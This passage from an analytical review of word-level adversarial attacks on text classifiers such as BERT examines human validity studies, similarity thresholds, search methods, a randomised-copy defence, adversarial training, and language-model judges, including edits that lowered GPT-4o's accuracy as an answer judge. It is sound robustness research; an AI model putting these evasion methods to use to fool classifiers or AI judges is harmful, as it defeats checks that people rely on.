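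TextFooler did far better than BAE. Its score of 85.9% is only three points below that of the originals, a difference that is not statistically significant. With 192 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 91%, so the true loss could be several points, but still much smaller than BAE's. Yet participants in the same survey rated TextFooler 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning, roughly halfway between "somehow" and "almost", and Hauser and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of its successful attacks preserve the meaning. For sentiment, most of TextFooler's edits evidently damage the meaning without changing the correct answer.

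This result covers only two-way sentiment classification of short reviews and may not carry over to tasks such as entailment, where changing a single word matters more.

### What does "around 90% invalid" count?

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports a much worse figure. According to the abstract, around 90% of the examples from existing attacks either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators. The researchers built their benchmark, AdvGLUE, by attacking five standard language tasks and keeping only the examples they considered sound. They removed about 90% of the examples, but people rejected only a small part of those removed.

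The filtering of word-level attacks had four steps.

1. Transfer. The researchers made each example to fool one of three models: BERT, RoBERTa or an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They discarded it unless it also fooled the other two.
2. Share of words changed. They discarded examples in which the attack had changed more than 15% of the words.
3. Agreement. Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining example, and it stayed only if at least four of them chose the same label.
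4. Original label. The label that most of them chose had to match the original one.

The table gives the average for five word-level attacks: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO, TextBugger and CompAttack, a combination the researchers built. The four step columns and "Kept" show shares of all successful attacks. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share kept among the examples people saw. RTE is another entailment dataset, QNLI tests whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP contains the Quora questions.

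| Dataset | Did not transfer | Too many words changed | Annotators disagreed | Different label | Kept | Kept, of those people saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 47% |
| MultiNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 29% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 42% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 30% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 32% |

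On SST-2, filtering removed more than three quarters of the examples before anyone read them. Annotators removed 12% of the total on that dataset, and between 10% and 14% on each of the five datasets. Most of the other removals have little to do with validity, since an edit that fools BERT but not RoBERTa, or one that changes a fifth of the words, may still preserve the meaning. In the abstract, Wang and colleagues attribute the whole 90% to changed meanings and misled annotators, but they explain later in the paper that most removals came from the first two filtering steps.

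The total share of examples removed is a poor measure of what readers thought. On SST-2, the filtering removed 90.6% of TextFooler's examples and 90.0% of TextBugger's. But of the examples that reached the annotators, only 37% of TextFooler's survived, compared with 78% of TextBugger's, which are mostly misspellings.

Even the last column of the table does not estimate how many ordinary attack outputs are valid. The transfer step probably makes the remaining examples less valid overall. If an attack changes "best" to "worst", all three models are likely to change their answers, correctly, and the program counts this as a successful transfer. The step is more likely to discard a harmless synonym that exploits a quirk of one model. The limit on changed words has the opposite effect because it removes the most heavily edited texts. Without human labels for the discarded examples, nobody can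 tell which effect is larger.

The agreement step is also strict, since annotators sometimes disagree about unedited texts. Wang and colleagues tested their qualified annotators on originals, and one annotator gave the right label 89.2% of the time on SST-2 and 80.4% on MultiNLI. If mistakes were independent, at least four out of five would be right for

0.892⁵ + 5 × 0.892⁴ × 0.108 ≈ 91%

of the SST-2 originals, and by the same formula for about 75% of the MultiNLI originals. The edited texts passed 47% and 29% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, because some texts are hard for everyone, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

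Fleiss' kappa gives a more direct comparison. It is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On QNLI, it was 0.68 for the original texts and 0.11, close to the level expected by chance, for the adversarial texts before human filtering. On SST-2 it fell from 0.74 to 0.26. (The averages for the adversarial texts also include some attacks that rewrite whole sentences.) Kappa rose again after the filtering, but it was bound to, because the filter kept only texts on which annotators agreed.

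Some sound examples did pass the filter, and they lowered the accuracy even of models that had not been used to select them. Averaged over the tasks, DeBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, correctly classified 65% of the surviving TextFooler examples, compared with about 93% of ordinary test data. A text that passed the filter may still read unnaturally, because the researchers deliberately kept texts with typos and grammatical errors if the annotators agreed on the label.

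### One synonym at a time

Both studies judged the combined effect of all the edits in a text. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested how replacing one word with a synonym affects the label. Its attack starts with a pair of synonyms and looks for a sentence in which exchanging them flips the classifier's answer. To find one, it changes a few words of a test sentence, without having to preserve the meaning. For example, it changed "a charming and sometimes affecting journey" to "a charming and sometimes painful journey". The classifier labeled the new sentence negative, but labeled it positive when "often" replaced "sometimes".

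The attack doesn't require the correct label of the new sentence. If the versions with "sometimes" and "often" have the same sentiment but the classifier labels them differently, it must be wrong about one of them.

To check that condition, the researchers took 100 successful attacks on SST-2 and had three people rate the sentiment of every version from 1 to 5. They used the median rating and grouped the ratings into negative, neutral and positive. The synonym left the sentiment unchanged in 85% of the original test sentences and 71% of the new ones.

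The 71% may be too low, because a pair of sentences counted as unchanged only if both were positive or both negative. A reader could easily consider "charming and sometimes painful" neutral, and two neutral sentences counted as a failure regardless of the synonym. The attack also picks the pair of synonyms that the classifier scores most differently, which favours poor matches. In one sentence about a film-maker, it replaced "career" with "quarry". On the other hand, each pair differs by only one word, and most attacks change several. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the substitution is harmless in most examples. Their figures support that, but 15% to 29% of the pairs may still have changed.

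The same annotators rated how natural the sentences were on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most natural. The original sentences, from film reviews, averaged 3.87 and the altered ones 3.63. The gap is small, but the attack typically changed only one or two words, and even the originals averaged below 4.

### Can readers tell which texts were altered?

Readers usually notice bigger edits. Participants in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues called 60.33% of the adversarial texts computer-altered, but also 21.43% of the originals. The second figure is how often people suspect ordinary reviews once they know that a program may have changed some of the words.

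Morris and colleagues had run a similar test three years earlier on MR reviews edited by TextFooler. They showed crowdworkers original and edited reviews in shuffled order and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. The results below are based on 1,000 answers for each kind of review.

| | Judged real | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 814 | 186 |
| Edited by TextFooler | 430 | 570 |

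The judges were right in (814 + 570) / 2,000 = 69.2% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. If the later survey is scored the same way, with originals and edited texts weighted equally, its participants were right in (78.6 + 60.3) / 2 ≈ 69.5% of cases. The two studies used different people and partly different attacks, so this close agreement is good evidence that readers who are looking for these edits can detect them, but not reliably. When Morris and colleagues repeated the test with TFAdjusted, their stricter version of TextFooler, accuracy fell to 58.8%.

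In both tests, altered texts made up about half of what people read. Outside an experiment they could be rare. Suppose that one review in a hundred is adversarial and that readers respond as they did in the larger survey. They would flag 60.3% of the adversarial reviews and 21.4% of the rest, so the adversarial share of the flagged reviews would be

(0.01 × 0.603) / (0.01 × 0.603 + 0.99 × 0.214) ≈ 3%

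Readers with no reason to expect altered text would presumably raise fewer false alarms but also miss more of the edits. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are impractical wherever people read the text. A 60% detection rate doesn't support so broad a conclusion, particularly since their sample contained many heavily edited texts and readers were more suspicious of texts with a larger share of words changed.

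Participants found it harder to identify the altered words than to suspect that a text had been altered. In the first part of the survey, they marked 45.28% of the changed words. But they got this question only if they had already called the text computer-altered, so the share across all the adversarial texts is closer to 0.60 × 0.45 ≈ 27%. In the second part, where participants knew how many words to look for, they found 52.38%. Some of those were lucky guesses, since picking words at random would have found about the same share of the changed words as the attacks had changed in an average text, which was about 23% in that part, judging by the published size groups.

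Participants seem to have suspected adversarial texts because they were hard to understand. They rated the clarity of these texts at 2.60 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.44 for the originals. They suspected 86.8% of the adversarial texts they found unclear but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, which is not much above the rate for originals.

The attacks that readers suspected least were often bad at preserving the label. Readers suspected BAE and CLARE less often than any other attack except FGA, yet those two had the lowest rate of correct labels. Both take their replacements from masked language models, so the new words tend to suit the sentence even when they reverse its label. TextFooler's replacements, by contrast, are often awkward but usually preserve the label. FGA did well on both measures, perhaps because it could change at most 20% of the words, while most of the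 others could change up to 40%.

Fluency in English made little difference to how readers labelled the texts or whether they noticed changes. Native speakers gave the original label to 70.7% of the adversarial texts, and people with limited proficiency gave it to 72.4%. People with professional proficiency, the group in between, were the most likely to call the texts computer-altered, doing so for 64.6% of them, compared with 57.0% for native speakers.

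### Do grammatical errors make readers suspicious?

Dyrmishi and colleagues claim, surprisingly, that grammatical errors do not make a text look altered. Their evidence is how often survey participants called an adversarial text computer-altered, broken down by their answer to the grammar question.

| Answer to the grammar question | Called computer-altered |
|---|---|
| Yes | 44.6% |
| No | 73.0% |
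| Not sure | 63.6% |

The researchers take "yes" to mean that the participant saw errors. Under that interpretation, people found ungrammatical texts less suspicious than grammatical ones, and the researchers conclude that perceived errors are not a relevant criterion for judging naturalness.

But this same question casts doubt on the survey's error counts. It asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" should mean no errors. If the table records participants' answers as given, they suspected 73.0% of the texts with errors and 44.6% of those without. This is the opposite of the published claim, and most people would expect it.

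The separate question about newly introduced errors doesn't have this ambiguity, so it allows a partial check. CLARE, BAE and FGA introduced errors least often, in 16.4%, 29.0% and 34.5% of cases, and readers also suspected those three attacks least. Across all nine attacks, suspicion has a correlation of about +0.56 with introduced errors and about −0.60 with the disputed measure, the share of texts said to contain errors. One would expect that negative correlation if the disputed measure actually counts the texts without errors.

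Nine attacks are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in other ways that affect suspicion. The researchers may also have recoded the answers before the analysis without mentioning it. Dyrmishi (2023) released the individual answers in *ACL_2023_Human_Study_Adversarial_Text.7z*, so comparing them with the wording of the question could resolve the doubt. Until someone does, the survey is poor evidence that attackers can ignore grammar.

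### Altered passages in long documents

Unlike someone judging a 20-word review, someone reading a research paper does not look at every word and has many more places to look. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied authors who alter passages of a paper so that a language model acting as peer reviewer gives it higher scores. They tested whether 31 master's and doctoral students who knew the field would notice the changes.

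The students first saw two papers and had to say which one had been altered. They then saw one altered paper, learned which kind of attack had produced it, and had to find the altered paragraph. In both tasks they could answer that they couldn't tell. The table includes three attacks of other kinds. DeepWordBug misspells words, PuncAttack inserts punctuation marks into them, and StyleAdv rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible.

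| Attack | Chose the right paper | Could not tell | Found the paragraph | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PuncAttack | 88% | 41% | 69% | 10% |
| StyleAdv | 73% | 24% | 21% | 34% |
| TextFooler | 63% | 45% | 26% | 7% |
| DeepWordBug | 62% | 55% | 96% | 14% |
| BERT-Attack | 50% | 72% | 8% | 10% |

The two percentages for each task often add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must leave out the people who couldn't tell. Every figure in the table fits a total of 29 answers. For BERT-Attack, 21 of the 29 people (72%) couldn't tell which paper it had altered, and four of the other eight chose the right one. Lin and colleagues describe this 50% as chance level, but with only eight answers, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 22% to 78%. The 72% who couldn't tell are better evidence that the edits were hard to see. When they are included, about 14% of people identified the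 paper altered by BERT-Attack, and 34% identified the one altered by TextFooler.

The students had more trouble with the two word-substitution attacks than with misspellings and stray punctuation, at least when looking for the altered paragraph. Once they knew that a paper contained misspellings, nearly everyone who gave an answer found them. A substituted word is harder to find because it is spelled correctly, so the reader has to think about whether it belongs there. Real reviewers would presumably notice less, since they would not know to look for changes.

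An example from Lin and colleagues suggests that BERT-Attack's changes are hard to notice because the new text reads naturally, even when the meaning changes. BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery" in one sentence. The new phrase means the opposite, but few readers would stop at it because it is grammatical and looks like ordinary technical writing. Lin and colleagues instead attribute the attack's low visibility to synonyms that preserve the meaning.

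## How many attacks succeed once the constraints are tightened?

Morris and colleagues' TFAdjusted keeps TextFooler's search but requires a word similarity of at least 0.9, a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 and no new errors according to LanguageTool. Against BERT, TextFooler succeeded on 85% to 95% of inputs and TFAdjusted succeeded on 5% to 15%, depending on the dataset.

The sentence threshold, like the word threshold, was based on human judgments. Morris and colleagues generated examples at five sentence thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per threshold. They chose 0.98 because the judges agreed, on average, that the examples generated at that threshold preserved the meaning. The encoder was a version of BERT trained on pairs of sentences, so 0.98 is not directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.878, which is a USE score.

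| Dataset | TextFooler's success | TFAdjusted's success | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The ratings rose to about 4 out of 5, the standard that Morris and colleagues had proposed, with Yelp just short of it.

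Most of the examples lost under the tighter constraints were poor ones. TextFooler fooled BERT on nine of the MR reviews in Morris and colleagues' random sample, and TFAdjusted succeeded on only one of those nine. The eight lost examples included "terribly jointed portrayals", but also the much milder change from "passable" to "presentable". In its one success, TFAdjusted changed "some clever bits" to "some clever traits", which is hardly better English.

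Herel and colleagues' results suggest how many acceptable examples TFAdjusted misses. When they counted only the examples that readers found similar in meaning to the original, ordinary TextFooler still had a success rate of 41.5% on MR, about four times TFAdjusted's. On Yelp the rates were close, at 7.2% and 5.3%. The comparison is rough because Herel and colleagues attacked RoBERTa and used a more lenient standard.

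### Which constraint made the difference?

Morris and colleagues removed one constraint at a time and ran the attack again. The table shows the resulting success rates.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
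| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

The word threshold reduced the attack's success far more than any other constraint, and the grammar check had almost no effect. Without the word threshold, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even though the sentence threshold of 0.98 still applied. That fits the evidence that sentence encoders give high similarity scores to almost any small edit.

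Adding the sentence check to the word threshold cut the attack success rate on IMDB from 45.0% to 13.9%. This is probably because the word threshold leaves few candidates for each word, so if the sentence check rejects one or two, the attack may have none left to try.

### The same constraints with a different search

Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues did for the genetic attack. The two attacks differ in their search methods and their constraints, so either could explain the higher rates. To separate these effects, Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same constraints against BERT on 1,000 MR reviews.

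| Constraints | Search | Success | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did better under both the loose and the strict constraints, though its lead under the strict ones is small enough to be due to chance. TextFooler's reported advantage must therefore have come from its looser constraints. Switching the constraints changed the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with at most four for switching the search. TextFooler's search does need far fewer queries, which is a practical advantage.

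*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) extended this comparison to ten search methods and three sources of candidate words. It set every similarity threshold at 0.9 and required matching parts of speech. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates of the ten methods against BERT.

| Source of candidates | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 29.9–47.2% | 17.0–21.8% | 18.3–20.1% |
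| WordNet | 53.7–74.9% | 53.4–65.8% | 46.2–52.6% |
| HowNet | 72.3–96.6% | 48.8–82.4% | 68.4–89.4% |

On every dataset, the worst search with WordNet or HowNet candidates succeeded more often than the best search with counter-fitted vectors. Yoo and colleagues applied the word-similarity threshold only to the vectors, assuming that words from a curated lexicon would already be similar in meaning. But most of the WordNet synonyms that PWWS substitutes match the wrong sense of the original word, so the higher rates for WordNet may come partly from worse examples.

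Under strict constraints, the order in which an attack tries words can make little difference. On MR, with candidates from the word vectors, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time with a random order and 17.0% with TextFooler's ranking. The ranking seemed crucial in Jin and colleagues' experiment, but their random version could change only a fixed share of the words, while this one could continue through the whole text.

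The genetic search also lost its lead once the comparison included beam search, which keeps several of the best partly edited texts at each step instead of one. The genetic search beat the widest beam search in only one of 15 comparisons and used more queries in 11 of them.

A better search can also improve the examples by replacing fewer words, which leaves fewer chances to damage the meaning. On Yelp reviews that every method successfully attacked using the vectors, the widest beam search changed 3.2% of the words, while TextFooler's ranking changed 6.9%.

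### Are thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 too strict?

Hauser and colleagues object that these thresholds discard substitutions that readers accept. They tried more moderate limits on TextFooler and always compared the edited text with the original so that it could not drift.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity (USE) | Success on AG's News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.878 | 24.9% | 49.2% |
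| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.90, the attack succeeded about as rarely as TFAdjusted had on other datasets, so the low success rates do not depend on choosing the most extreme thresholds. Hauser and colleagues did not ask people to rate the examples that passed these thresholds, so nobody knows how many preserved the original meaning.

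Even a minimum word similarity of 0.5, which TextFooler already used, greatly weakened the attacks that had no such limit. On AG's News, it lowered PWWS's success rate from 65.0% to 16.4%, BERT-Attack's from 79.4% to 20.7% and BAE's from 14.3% to 0.3%. On Yelp, BERT-Attack did best of the three, but its rate fell from 93.5% to 49.5%.

Chiang and Lee have the opposite complaint, that TFAdjusted accepts too many bad edits, especially inflected forms that LanguageTool misses. Both complaints can be true because the 0.9 threshold is applied to closeness in a vector space, not suitability for the sentence. It excludes "presentable" as a replacement for "passable" but admits "films" for "film".

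The rate of genuine synonym attacks is therefore even lower than TFAdjusted's success rate, though that success rate needs less correction if attacks only have to preserve the label.

### A defence that cuts success below 5%

Hauser and colleagues also changed the classifier. Their defence has a training step and a step that runs whenever the classifier reads a text.

During training, they find the 40% of words that most affect the model's output, excluding stop words, and replace them with random neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors. The model learns from both versions of each text, with the same label. Because attacks tend to pick words of low similarity, the method favours these too. It replaces a word w with a candidate v with probability

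p(v) = (1 − cos(w, v)) / Σ (1 − cos(w, vⱼ))

where the sum runs over all candidates above the similarity threshold. If there were two candidates, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, it would choose the first 20% of the time and the second 80%.

When the trained classifier receives a text, the second step makes eight copies and randomly replaces 40% of the words in each, again leaving stop words unchanged. It then adds up the model's scores for the eight copies and chooses the class with the highest total. An attack may depend on a few carefully chosen words, and random replacement is likely to disturb them in most of the copies.

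| Version of BERT | TextFooler's success, AG's News | TextFooler's success, Yelp | Accuracy on normal text, AG's News | Accuracy on normal text, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 90.5% | 94.6% | 97.3% |
| Training step only | 52.4% | 29.8% | 94.8% | 97.1% |
| Random copies only | 10.3% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 94.5% |
| Both | 3.9% | 4.4% | 93.8% | 96.6% |

With both steps, PWWS and BERT-Attack also succeeded less than 5% of the time, but only in versions with an added minimum word similarity of 0.5. The two steps lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point.

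However, Hauser and colleagues ran each attack on the model without the random copies, then checked how many of the finished examples still worked when the copies were added. The attacks therefore never searched for edits that could survive the copies. A real attacker would query the whole system. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that such an attack would still be difficult, but they did not test it.

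The defence may also make the classifier less sensitive to real changes of meaning. It trains BERT to keep its answer when 40% of the words are replaced by neighbours with a similarity as low as 0.5, and Hauser and colleagues concede that the validity of such texts is debatable. Chen and colleagues found that a similar method made BERT more likely to miss antonyms. The success rate does not measure this problem, because it counts the original label as correct even when an edit has reversed the text's meaning.

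### Does a failed search show that BERT is robust?

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than attack papers suggest, and their results support this for the attacks they tested. Morris and colleagues conclude more narrowly that models are "relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks" when the edits must preserve meaning and grammar.

A failed attack is weak evidence that no valid example exists, because the search tries only a tiny share of the permitted combinations. In Yoo and colleagues' strictest setting, TextFooler's ranking succeeded on 33.7% of Yelp reviews and the swarm search from SememePSO on 47.2%. For at least 13.5% of the reviews, TextFooler's ranking missed a text that passed every constraint and fooled BERT. TFAdjusted uses the same kind of search as TextFooler, so its 5.3% success rate on Yelp is a minimum for the share of reviews that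 can be successfully attacked under its constraints.

The candidate sets are another limitation. They contain very few good synonyms, and an attack can't use one that is missing. It also can't reorder a sentence or replace a phrase, and Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would handle paraphrases that preserve the meaning.

Certified methods calculate whether any combination of permitted substitutions could change the model's answer, instead of searching for one that does. A proof of this kind covers only the permitted substitutions, and Hauser and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such methods did not scale to large models and datasets.

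Chiang and Lee consider it possible either that there are no real synonym attacks and the models are robust, or that such attacks exist and better methods will make them easier to find.

### Adversarial examples written by people

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* tested whether people choose synonyms better than software does. In the study, 43 crowdworkers edited 170 IMDB reviews to fool a RoBERTa classifier. They could replace words one for one but not insert or delete any, and were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. The screen highlighted the words that mattered most to the model and showed its new prediction after each round of changes. Participants had to try at least 15 rounds per review.

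Crowdworkers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the reviews when they had to follow rules on meaning and grammar, compared with 86% in a practice task without those rules. Researchers with experience in language processing did worse under the same rules.

Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the edited reviews from 1 to 5. The study ran four algorithms, including a faster variant of the genetic attack, on the same reviews. The fourth column of the table multiplies the second by the third to estimate how often an attack both fooled the model and kept the sentiment.

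| Attacker | Success | Successful examples that kept the sentiment | Fooled the model and kept the sentiment | Average loss of naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 0.50 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | −0.16 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 0.67 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 0.20 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 0.17 |

The human attackers did worst at preserving sentiment, although the researchers had explicitly asked them to preserve the meaning. This is possibly because they could watch the model's confidence, and a sure way to get a classifier to label a review positive is to make the review more positive. The sentiment figures exclude texts with an average rating of exactly 3, which probably makes all the attackers look slightly better.

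The naturalness figures cover only successful examples that kept the sentiment. The human examples did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any algorithm, but there were only about 50 of them, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. LanguageTool found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 34.7% of the human examples, 56.5% of TextFooler's and 92.4% of BAE's. SememePSO had the lowest rate, at 22.4%.

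TextFooler's 92% shows that preserving a long review's label is much easier than preserving its meaning. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". Readers still gave the whole review the lowest possible sentiment rating, so the classifier's switch to "positive" was clearly a mistake, even though "neatest" is not a synonym for "dullest".

Many more label-preserving adversarial examples evidently exist than TFAdjusted finds. People found edits that fooled RoBERTa and kept the sentiment for about 28% of the reviews, while TFAdjusted succeeded on 13.9% of IMDB reviews against BERT. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the raters judged only sentiment.

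The study emphasises that people needed only 10.9 queries per successful example that kept the sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for SememePSO. But the human figure leaves out the queries used to choose which words to highlight, one for each word in the text, or roughly 200 for an average IMDB review. People's advantage over TextFooler is therefore much smaller than it looks.

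### Do stricter examples make better training data?

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data with their original labels. If an edit changes the correct label, the model learns a wrong answer, so stricter constraints should help.

Morris and colleagues attacked the 9,595 reviews in the MR training set with both methods. TextFooler produced 7,382 examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. They added each set to the original data and trained BERT five times on each combination. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, and TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. But TextFooler added about nine times as many examples, so the difference in accuracy may not be due to the quality of the examples.

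Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit, but Jin and colleagues had reported an improvement. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between training runs, and suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset and happened to get a good result.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, did find a benefit using A2T, an attack with fairly strict constraints. They trained BERT and RoBERTa once on ordinary data, then three more times on that data plus new adversarial examples. Before each additional round, they attacked the current model until the number of adversarial examples equaled 20% of the training set. To reduce computation, A2T ranks words using a single calculation of the model's gradients instead of deleting each word in turn. It took 5,988 seconds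 to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, about a third of TextFooler's time.

The training lowered the success rate of the same attack by up to 70%. It also helped against a variant that takes its candidates from BERT. In Yoo and Qi's tests, the trained BERT correctly classified more than 70% of the examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT on IMDB and Yelp.

Yoo and Qi may have succeeded where Morris and colleagues did not because they generated new examples for each round. Examples generated only once target a model that training then changes. Hauser and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. When they trained BERT on a fixed collection of TextFooler examples, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 56.2% on AG's News but rose from 90.5% to 95.1% on Yelp. Generating examples during training lowered the rate to 34.5% on AG's News and 59.5% on Yelp. This took 160 hours on AG's News,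 compared with five and a half hours for the training step of their own defence.

In Yoo and Qi's experiments, training with replacement words from the counter-fitted vectors sometimes improved accuracy on ordinary text, while training with those from BERT tended to reduce it.

### The standard recipes in 2026

Some researchers still use the original attacks without stricter constraints. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested whether language models can judge which of two long answers people would prefer. They edited the answers with TextAttack's versions of TextFooler and the misspelling attack DeepWordBug, choosing edits that fooled a smaller model, ModernBERT. They say the edits preserve meaning and should not affect people's preferences, but they do not report asking anyone to check.

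GPT-4o's accuracy was 2.6% lower on the TextFooler texts and 10.7% lower on the misspelled ones than on the original answers. Jahan and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in GPT-4o as a judge. But if an edit turned part of the better answer into nonsense, GPT-4o may have been right to prefer the other one. It may also have been right to penalize misspellings, because grammar and fluency are among the nine criteria that Jahan and colleagues propose for judging answers.

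The TextAttack documentation page *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* urges users to be "EXTREMELY mindful" of the quality of the examples and recommends thresholds based on human evaluation. The library's standard version of TextFooler nevertheless keeps the original, looser thresholds, so running it unchanged produces the kind of examples that failed Morris and colleagues' standard for preserving meaning.

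## Can language models replace human raters?

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so since 2023 some researchers have instead used a language model, called a judge, to compare the original and edited texts and return a verdict or a score. Unlike a sentence encoder, a judge can identify which change is a problem. It can replace human raters only if its verdicts are accurate on adversarial texts, which are stranger than ordinary paraphrases.

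### Success rates after people and GPT-4 removed the invalid examples

Zhou and colleagues counted the successes of five published attacks again, keeping only the examples that people judged consistent in meaning with the original. They then repeated the count with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column of the table, calculated from the first two, gives the share of each attack's successes that people rejected.

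| Attack | Success rate as usually counted | Valid according to people | Valid according to GPT-4 | Successes that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% | 44% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% | 67% |
| Genetic attack (faster variant) | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% | 69% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 82% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 88% |

BERTScore gave no hint of this. The examples from every attack averaged more than 94 out of 100.

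According to the abstract, existing attacks generate "up to 87.9% invalid adversarial examples". That figure is the percentage-point drop in BAE's success rate, from 99.6% to 11.7%. People rejected 88.3% of BAE's successes (87.9 / 99.6). The two numbers are nearly equal because BAE succeeded on almost every text. The gap is larger for A2T, whose success rate fell by 34.9 points while people rejected 44% of its successes.

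Human judges accepted 18% of TextFooler's successful examples, more than the 4% Hauser and colleagues estimated and within the 8% to 43% that Herel and colleagues found on different datasets. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of judges or the score at which an example counted as valid, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the attacks.

GPT-4's totals are within seven percentage points of the human totals for every attack, but totals can match even when individual verdicts differ. For example, two judges could each accept 20 of 100 texts without accepting any of the same ones.

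### Training a small judge on GPT-4's scores

GPT-4 is too slow and costly to run at every step of an attack, so Zhou and colleagues used it to train a much smaller judge. They ran TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PWWS against BERT on five datasets and collected about 13,800 successful examples. GPT-4 received each original text and its altered version with the changed words marked, wrote a short analysis, and scored how consistent their meanings were from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). They trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, to produce the same kind of analysis and score.

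The evidence that these scores can stand in for human ones is a comparison on the five-point scale.

| Judges compared | Same score | Within one point | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people | 72% | 99% | 0.28 |
| Small judge and GPT-4 | 66% | 97% | 0.39 |
| Small judge and people | 86% | 99% | 0.15 |

Zhou and colleagues concede that the exact matches "may not be very convincing" and rely on the 99% agreement within one point. But that level of agreement is easy to reach on a five-point scale. Two judges who picked scores at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. Agreement is even easier here because most of the texts are bad. For attacks on BERT, the small judge's average scores ranged from 1.25 to 2.35, depending on the attack and dataset. A program that always answered 2 would be within one point whenever the true score was 1, 2 or 3.

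Zhou and colleagues also report that a Mann–Whitney test found no significant difference between GPT-4's scores and people's. That test compares the distributions of two sets of scores, so it would find no difference between judges who gave the same number of 1s and 5s but to different texts.

A one-point difference in score matters a great deal when a cutoff separates valid from invalid examples. The next table gives attack success rates against BERT on MR when the small judge removes low-scoring examples after the attack finishes.

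| Attack | No filter | Minimum score 2 | Minimum score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 71.8% | 54.0% | 19.6% |
| PWWS | 79.8% | 44.8% | 18.4% |
| Genetic attack (faster variant) | 87.1% | 57.1% | 20.9% |
| TextFooler | 93.9% | 50.3% | 16.0% |
| BAE | 96.3% | 27.0% | 4.9% |

TextFooler therefore succeeds on either half or a sixth of the reviews, depending on a one-step difference that the agreement test counts as agreement. The 86% exact match between the small judge and people is better evidence. It is surprisingly high for a model that learned only from GPT-4, which matched people 72% of the time.

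### Putting the judge inside the attack

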